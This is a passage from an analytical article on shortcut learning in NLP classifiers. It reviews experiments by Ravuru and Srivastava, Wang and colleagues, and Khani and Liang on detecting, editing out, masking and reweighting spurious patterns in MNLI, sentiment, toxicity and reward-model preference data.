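The program uses 70% of the data to test whether each pattern correlates with a label, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the check on the other 30%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. For example, 83% of the pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis are contradictions, which gives odds of nearly 5 to 1. Without the pattern, the odds are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10. The program keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, coverage and precision.

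**Screening on contrary examples.** A pattern that points to contradiction also appears in some pairs that are not contradictions. The program checks whether the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern, and drops the pattern if the model does not. All ten MNLI patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

**Editing the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule no longer holds for them but the correct label stays the same. The program runs the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and the program rejects the edit if the two labels differ. GPT-4o gets feedback on each failure and can try again.

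**Measuring the shift.** For every accepted edit, the program calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. If a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.75, Δp is −0.15, or −15 points. A pattern counts as exploited if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test, which compares the average with the variation between edits, is significant at the 1% level.

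A complete run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search with an open model instead of GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B judged eight of the final ten patterns to be similar, but the researchers did not repeat the editing test.

### What the edits confirmed on MNLI

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The shifts in the table appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were smaller than 3 points for the patterns that only BERT exploited.

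| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift, in points | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| High overall word overlap | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
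| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

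A strong correlation in the data is a poor guide to how much a model depends on a pattern. The three largest shifts were for word overlap, even though the odds ratios there were only about 3. The results for RoBERTa also show that two models can learn different shortcuts from the same training data.

The last row is weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation, although it is the paper's main example of this. The average shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of the shifts that did count for BERT, but it failed the test because there were only 27 usable examples (p = 0.113). Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The rule is also almost a special case of "opposite absolutes", which BERT did exploit according to a test with 47 examples. Any pair that satisfies the narrower rule also satisfies the wider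 one, unless its premise also contains a word like "no" or "never". It is fair to call the shortcut "not confirmed", but the data don't justify calling it "not exploited".

One problem with the confirmed patterns is that some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model's probability of contradiction rightly falls from 0.90 to 0.20. These edits alone would shift the average by −7 points, about as much as the smallest confirmed effects. This is close to a worst case, since the reviewer's five cases were not clear changes of label, but it makes shifts of 7 or 8 points less convincing than shifts of 15.

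Large edits also change more than the pattern. If an entailment can share at most two words with its premise, GPT-4o has to rewrite most of it, including common words like "the". The result may be harder to classify because recognising an entailment without shared words takes more knowledge, not because the model relies on a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the average shift with zero. Comparing it with the shift from rewrites that change as much of the text but keep the pattern would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of rewriting.

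Their printed example shows another difficulty, which is that an edit can remove the words a rule checks for without removing the negation. The premise is about the pagoda form of temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that temples may take this form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The label is still contradiction, but the negation rule is now false because it checks for 21 specific words, which include "can't" but not "cannot". The instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing listed words with unlisted synonyms, yet this edit passed. A small shift after such an edit could mean that the model relies on negation in general, whatever words express it.

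Finally, one edit often removes several patterns. The Nepal edit removed four, and each is credited with the whole shift. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat a shift as an upper limit on any one pattern's contribution.

For word overlap, at least, HANS provides independent evidence. On one group of HANS pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the ordinary BERT models were right only 9.5% of the time on average, compared with 80.5% for RoBERTa. This fits UNMASK's finding that BERT exploits overlap. But UNMASK gives both models the verdict "exploited" although BERT is far easier to mislead, so the verdict doesn't measure how easily overlap misleads a model.

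### Why no sentiment words counted as exploited

Ravuru and Srivastava next applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB. Almost all the patterns it found were groups of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Their odds ratios averaged 4.94 on SST-2 and 5.14 on IMDB, higher than those of most MNLI patterns.

Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples for the editing test, and none counted as exploited. The average shifts were about −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because opinion words express what the task measures. But they describe the patterns as correlations that "models have learned to ignore", and the experiment doesn't show that.

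The edits had to keep the sentiment of the text. If an edit removes "terrific", the rest of the review must still express praise, and the model can respond to that praise instead. A toy example is a logistic regression with coefficients of 2 for "terrific", 2 for "adored" and 0 for everything else.

| Text | Total z | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| "a terrific film" | 2 | 0.88 |
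| "a film" (deletion) | 0 | 0.50 |
| "a film I adored" (label-preserving edit) | 2 | 0.88 |

This classifier depends only on opinion words, yet replacing "terrific" with "adored" produces no shift, so UNMASK would report that it doesn't exploit "terrific". Deleting the word causes a fall of 38 points, which suggests the opposite. Both results are correct, because deletion tests whether the word contributes, while the edit tests whether another expression of praise can have the same effect.

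The toy classifier would also label "a hardly terrific film" positive, so a shift near zero shows only that a model doesn't need the listed words in particular, not that it understands context. A model can do without those words more easily in longer texts. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, and most will express the same opinion several times.

The result also doesn't mean that these classifiers have no shortcuts. UNMASK tested only patterns from its top ten, so the editing test could not detect reliance on a pattern ranked lower. On IMDB, the top ten were all opinion words. They included no directors, actors or ratings such as "4/10", although Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that ratings can sway a BERT classifier on IMDB.

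The experiment also has limits. Ravuru and Srivastava trained one BERT model on each collection, with a single random seed, and did not include RoBERTa. Their human reviewer checked edits for inference and toxicity but not for sentiment. The tiny shifts are still a useful comparison for the MNLI results, because they suggest that a GPT-4o rewrite does not in itself make BERT much less confident.

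### Why insults did count

On the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments, by contrast, UNMASK counted both BERT and RoBERTa as exploiting all ten patterns. The table gives the average shift in the probability of a toxic label for six of the patterns, from one training run.

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
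| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The insults produced the largest shift, 67 points, although they are the least plausible shortcuts on the list. In Wang and Culotta's toxicity data, a comment is toxic if it is, for example, rude, disrespectful or offensive, so "idiot" should count as genuine by their test. It plays the same part in toxicity detection as "terrific" does in sentiment analysis, yet words like "terrific" produced a shift of less than one point.

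One explanation is that the edits removed the toxicity along with the insults. "You are an idiot" contains nothing toxic except the insult. Using a different insult would be the simplest way to preserve the label, but the instructions forbid unlisted synonyms, so GPT-4o would have to write something like "You couldn't find your own feet with a map". If it wrote "I disagree with you" instead, the predicted probability of toxicity should fall, and a large shift would suggest that the classifier is good.

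The checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3-32B had to classify each edited comment as still toxic, and the human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edits on CivilComments had kept their label. The reviewer saw five edits for each pattern, so at least four of the five for derogatory terms must have kept their label. If edits that removed the toxicity lowered the probability by 90 points and the others had no effect, about three quarters of the edits would have to remove the toxicity to produce an average shift of 67 points. In that case, the chance that four or more edits in a random sample of five kept the toxicity would be less than 2%. This calculation assumes that the only reviewer judged the edits correctly.

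An edit can also make a comment milder without changing its label. In Wang and Culotta's data, up to ten people rated each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least 70% of them rated it toxic. Replacing a blunt insult with a sarcastic remark might lower that share from 100% to 75%. The label would stay the same, but a drop in the classifier's confidence would be justified. If CivilComments raters react similarly, some of the shift reflects a real difference in severity.

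The remaining possibility is that both classifiers depend too heavily on blunt insults and miss other forms of hostility. That would be a fault, because people can easily be abusive without using a word like "idiot". But "idiot" would still not be a shortcut in the sense that "Spielberg" is, because the classifiers would be relying too much on good evidence. The remedy would be to train them on other kinds of abuse, not to make them ignore insults.

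The evidence is stronger for identity words, but the size of their effect is uncertain. The shifts in the table come from edits that removed several patterns at once. If a comment insults a religious group, GPT-4o may remove both the group's name and the insult, and the full drop then counts as the effect of the religious keyword. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT; only interjections failed (p = 0.068). So identity words have some effect of their own, but it may be much smaller than 50 points.

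The screening step is more relevant to the harm people worry about. It tests whether the model calls acceptable comments that contain a pattern toxic more often than comments without it. All the identity patterns passed this test for both models, so harmless comments mentioning these groups were more likely to be flagged. These patterns covered six of the eight identities that CivilComments annotates, missing "male" and "female". By contrast, a simpler search that ranked single words by their association with the toxic label returned only insults in its top ten.

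### Preference data without a model to test

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection in which each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers use such collections to evaluate reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and help train it. This experiment did not include a reward model, so it stopped after the statistical stage.

| Part of the collection | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
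|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.6 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |

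In another part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the Harry Potter pattern to noise from one topic. They say the other findings recover known biases of reward models, and some, such as the link with length, match earlier work. But the search found only correlations in the collection, and the MNLI results show that the strength of a correlation is a poor predictor of how a model will use it.

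The strongest pattern also may not be spurious. If a user asks for someone's private details, refusing may be the right response, and a refusal phrase would then be legitimate evidence of a good answer, just as "terrific" is legitimate evidence of a positive review. The apology is more questionable evidence because a response can refuse without apologizing. One could test whether a reward model depends on the apology by writing pairs of refusals that differ only in whether they include it, then comparing their scores.

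## What happens when the listed words are removed?

A developer with a list of suspected shortcuts can delete those words, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy again. If "Spielberg" is a shortcut, deleting it should improve accuracy on reviews where the name misleads the model. Deleting "terrific" should usually lower accuracy, because the word is legitimate evidence. But accuracy can also change for other reasons, and an average over all the test texts can hide both the gain and the loss.

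### Where a shortcut helps and where it misleads

Wang and Culotta therefore split the test sentences into a majority group, where the spurious word helps the classifier, and a minority group, where it misleads the classifier. For example, positive sentences that mention Spielberg and negative ones that mention Seagal belong to the majority group, while negative sentences that mention Spielberg and positive ones that mention Seagal belong to the minority group.

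Words were removed step by step, starting with those the word classifier had rated most likely to be spurious. AUC for the minority group rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and up to 30 on Kindle reviews, while AUC for the majority group fell by about 20 points on both. On the toxicity data, minority-group accuracy rose by up to 20 points for Wikipedia comments and up to 30 for tweets.

On the film reviews, removing words in this order worked much better for the minority group than removing important words at random. Random removal also deletes genuine words, so this suggests that the choice of words mattered, not just the number removed.

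The score for the two groups together fell as more words went, because the majority group was larger. The numbers below are made up.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the majority group | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the minority group | 40% | 65% |
| Overall, with 80 majority and 20 minority sentences | 84% | 77% |
| Overall, with 50 of each | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Removing the shortcut from the classifier looks like a mistake when the reviews have the old mixture, but an improvement when they have the other one. A developer who expects new reviews to have the old mixture therefore has a reason to keep the shortcut.

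The drop in the majority group's score also overstates the damage. By definition, the spurious word agrees with the correct label in every sentence of that group, which inflated the original classifier's score there.

### Masking in training, in testing or in both

Wang and colleagues masked, or hid, the shortcut words that annotators had confirmed. They either masked the training texts and retrained the model, masked only the test texts without retraining, or masked both sets and retrained. They tested each classifier on a collection it had not been trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent.

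| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

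Masking the words only at test time made almost no difference or slightly worsened the results. This makes sense for a kitchen model tested on film sentences, which rarely mention Cuisinart and so contain little to mask. Masking the brand during training has more effect because the model then has to learn from the other words.

The largest gain, from 71.45% to 72.82%, is only 12 sentences, from 623 correct to 635. These counts follow from the table's SST-2 percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of the SST-2 development set. Retraining BERT with a different random seed might change the result by as much, and Wang and colleagues give only one figure for each setting. The smaller gain for the model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on electronics reviews may be more reliable. If they tested on all 10,000 electronics reviews they describe,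 masking during training reduced the errors from 178 to 140.

Masking the listed words at both training and test time lowered accuracy by 0.56 points when the classifier was trained on SST-2 and tested on electronics reviews. This may be because the confirmed shortcuts for SST-2 include "qualities" and "longest", which a customer might well use to judge a product.

Wang and colleagues also report results for a "challenging" subset, the kitchen reviews that contain shortcuts and that the original model got wrong. Accuracy on this subset rises from 0.0 to 0.18 with masking at test time, and to 0.24 with masking during training. The paper gives no unit, but these must be fractions, meaning 18% and 24%, because the subset is too small for them to be percentages. The original model was 99.15% accurate on reviews with shortcuts, and the test set has at most 10,000 reviews, so the subset has at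 most 85. Correcting just one of them would raise accuracy by more than one percentage point.

Even 24% is weak evidence, because the original model scores zero on this subset by construction and almost any change would appear to help. After masking during training, accuracy on all the reviews with shortcuts was still 99.15%, so the new model must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected. Retraining the same model without masking would have shown how many of the corrections were due to chance.

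### Gendered words in biographies

The third test uses the classifier that separates surgeons from other physicians, where the shortcuts are gendered words such as "she" and "Mr".

| Masking | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
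| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking during training closed the gap by making the classifier worse for women, and slightly worse for men, though Wang and colleagues present the smaller gaps as evidence of a fairer model. If they tested on the 2,519 development biographies, the overall figures imply that about 1,580 were of women and that errors on those rose from about 8 to about 120.

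The likely cause is that "she" and "he" were missing from the training biographies but appeared in nearly every test biography. Masking the gendered words in both sets removes this mismatch, and overall accuracy returns to within 0.12 points of the original. This is good evidence that the classifier can do the task without those words. A gap of 4.60 points remains, which the masked words can't have caused directly. First names or other traces of gender may contribute, or the men's biographies may be harder to classify.

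Accuracy by gender also doesn't separate out female surgeons and male physicians, the people the shortcut leads the classifier to mislabel. If they are as rare in the test biographies as in the training data, a classifier that labelled every woman a physician would still score well for women.

### Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

A Stanford AI Lab blog post lists three reasons for a drop in accuracy and matches each with a remedy.

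1. The genuine features may be too noisy or incomplete, so that even the best possible model needs the spurious one. The remedy is better features.
2. The removal may damage genuine features as well. For example, deleting "animated" from every review also deletes it from "an animated performance". The remedy is more precise removal.
3. The model may have seen too little training data, in which case the spurious feature affects its assumptions about texts unlike any it has seen. The remedy is more varied data.

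The second problem can be severe in image classification. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, masked parts of images in eight datasets with known spurious correlations. Relative to its original value, accuracy in the worst group rose by as much as 82.5% in some datasets and fell by as much as 100% in others. They trace the instability to cases where the background matches the text label more closely than the object does.

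Khani and Liang (2020) demonstrate the third and least obvious reason in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They use a linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. The correct answer is always 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the two genuine features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a constant, so it adds no information to the genuine features.

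The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the correct answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as neural networks may also tend to do. Without s, it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, for a sum of 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, for a sum of only 2. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

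Using s therefore effectively gives z₂, which never varied in training, a weight of α, while the model without s gives it a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so the spurious feature helps when α is between 0 and 4 and hurts when α is below 0 or above 4. Here are two cases for a new example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1.

| α | Prediction with s | Prediction without s | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
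| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature may not help even when the data is balanced so that the feature is independent of the correct answer. Whether removal helps also depends on the genuine features in the training and test data.

They then masked 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", in Wikipedia comments. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 500 labelled comments.

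| | Terms visible | Terms masked |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy if each comment gets the most misleading term | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Largest accuracy gap between terms, toxic comments | 70.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between terms, non-toxic comments | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |

Removing the listed words lowered overall accuracy by about one point, but the effect on some comments was much larger. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points for toxic ones. The masked classifier flags fewer harmless comments about gay people but misses more abuse, so whether it is better depends on which error does more harm.

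Some of the lost accuracy came from removing relevant evidence. Khani and Liang found comments that would be toxic about one group but not about another, and masking erases that difference. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic label on "username is gay". A classifier that disagrees with such a label is counted as wrong on the test, although its prediction is arguably better.

The small training set may have made the loss of accuracy larger than it would be for most developers. In an experiment with images of digits, Khani and Liang found that the accuracy gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as they added training data. They also recovered about half the lost accuracy on the toxic comments, reaching 89.6%, by using the unmasked classifier to label extra comments and then training the masked one on them.

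If the list is incomplete, removing the listed words can also make the classifier rely more on the spurious words that remain. In a version of the regression with two spurious features, each has a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. If a developer deletes "Spielberg" but misses the name of an actor who often appears in his films, the classifier may rely on that name more than before.

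### Reweighting instead of deleting

Reweighting leaves the words in place and changes how much each training example counts. Suppose 90 positive and 10 negative training sentences mention Spielberg. A developer can count each of the negative sentences nine times, or keep only ten of the positive ones. The name then no longer predicts the label in the training data, and because it stays in the training text, later text that contains it isn't unfamiliar to the model. Wang and Culotta tried the second option as a comparison, shrinking the majority group to the size of the minority group. Like deletion, reweighting requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

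Ravuru and Srivastava apply the idea to the patterns that their editing test confirmed in CivilComments. Each pattern divides the comments into four groups, by whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. They draw equal numbers of comments from the four groups and pool the samples for all the patterns. They then use the pooled samples to retrain only the model's last layer, which turns the final vector into a label. This technique is called deep feature reweighting.

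| Method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.97% | 55.66% |
| Balanced groups, last layer retrained | 71.84% | 72.12% |
| Balanced groups, whole model retrained | 67.03% | 71.78% |
| Patterns erased from the model's vectors | 65.41% | 64.55% |

BERT's score on its worst group rose by 12.87 points, while its average score fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. Earlier work that used hand-labelled identity groups had reached 70.1%, so the automatic patterns did about as well without that labelling.

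Of these methods, erasing the patterns from the vectors is closest to deleting words. It helped on CivilComments but lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on MNLI, where the patterns include word overlap and negation, both necessary features in Joshi and colleagues' terms. Product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a model that absorbs the bias, was much less destructive. A version that also reweights the groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to 64.99%, and lowered it on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. Retraining only the last layer didn't help there, so the best method depends on the task.

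Ravuru and Srivastava also tried treating opinion words in IMDB reviews as if they were spurious. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.07% to 91.85% when they retrained the last layer and to 92.04% when they used product of experts. They take this as a sign that correcting for patterns a model doesn't exploit brings no benefit. But the result doesn't show that opinion words are unnecessary, because every review still contained them. The accuracy figures also come from one training run and are averaged over ordinary test reviews, so they could miss changes in small groups, such as favourable reviews that contain "worst".

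### What a gain in accuracy proves about a word

Correcting for insults can also raise worst-group accuracy, even though insults are genuine evidence of toxicity. As a comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava built groups from the ten insults that their simpler single-word search found. Retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to an average of 64.80%, although the three runs varied widely. With product of experts, worst-group accuracy was 69.34% using the insult list and 65.96% using the patterns that UNMASK found.

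A gain like this suggests that the classifier was using the words badly, perhaps by giving them too much weight. It doesn't show that the words are irrelevant to the correct label.

Deleting a genuine word can even raise accuracy on the minority group. Suppose a developer defines the groups by "terrific", so that the minority group contains complaints such as "a terrific cast, wasted". Deleting "terrific" will probably raise accuracy on this group, because it removes the only praise in such sentences. The same tends to happen with any word with a large weight, since the minority group consists of the sentences where the word points to the wrong label.

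A better test would use new texts in which "Spielberg" is equally common in praise and complaints. Removing the name should then help the classifier or make no difference, apart from the side effects that Khani and Liang describe. Removing "terrific" from ordinary reviews should hurt the classifier, even after retraining, unless the reviews contain other praise. Removing the same number of randomly chosen important words, as Wang and Culotta did, also helps separate the effect of removing the listed words from the effect of removing any important words.

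A lack of improvement after removing a feature doesn't show that the feature is legitimate either. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, so length was an obvious shortcut. Cutting every article to at most 50 words and retraining changed the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922. The held-out articles came from the same collection, where relying on length does no harm, and many real articles were still shorter than the fake ones after the cut. Haroon did not test the retrained model on news from another source, where removing the shortcut would have been more likely to help.
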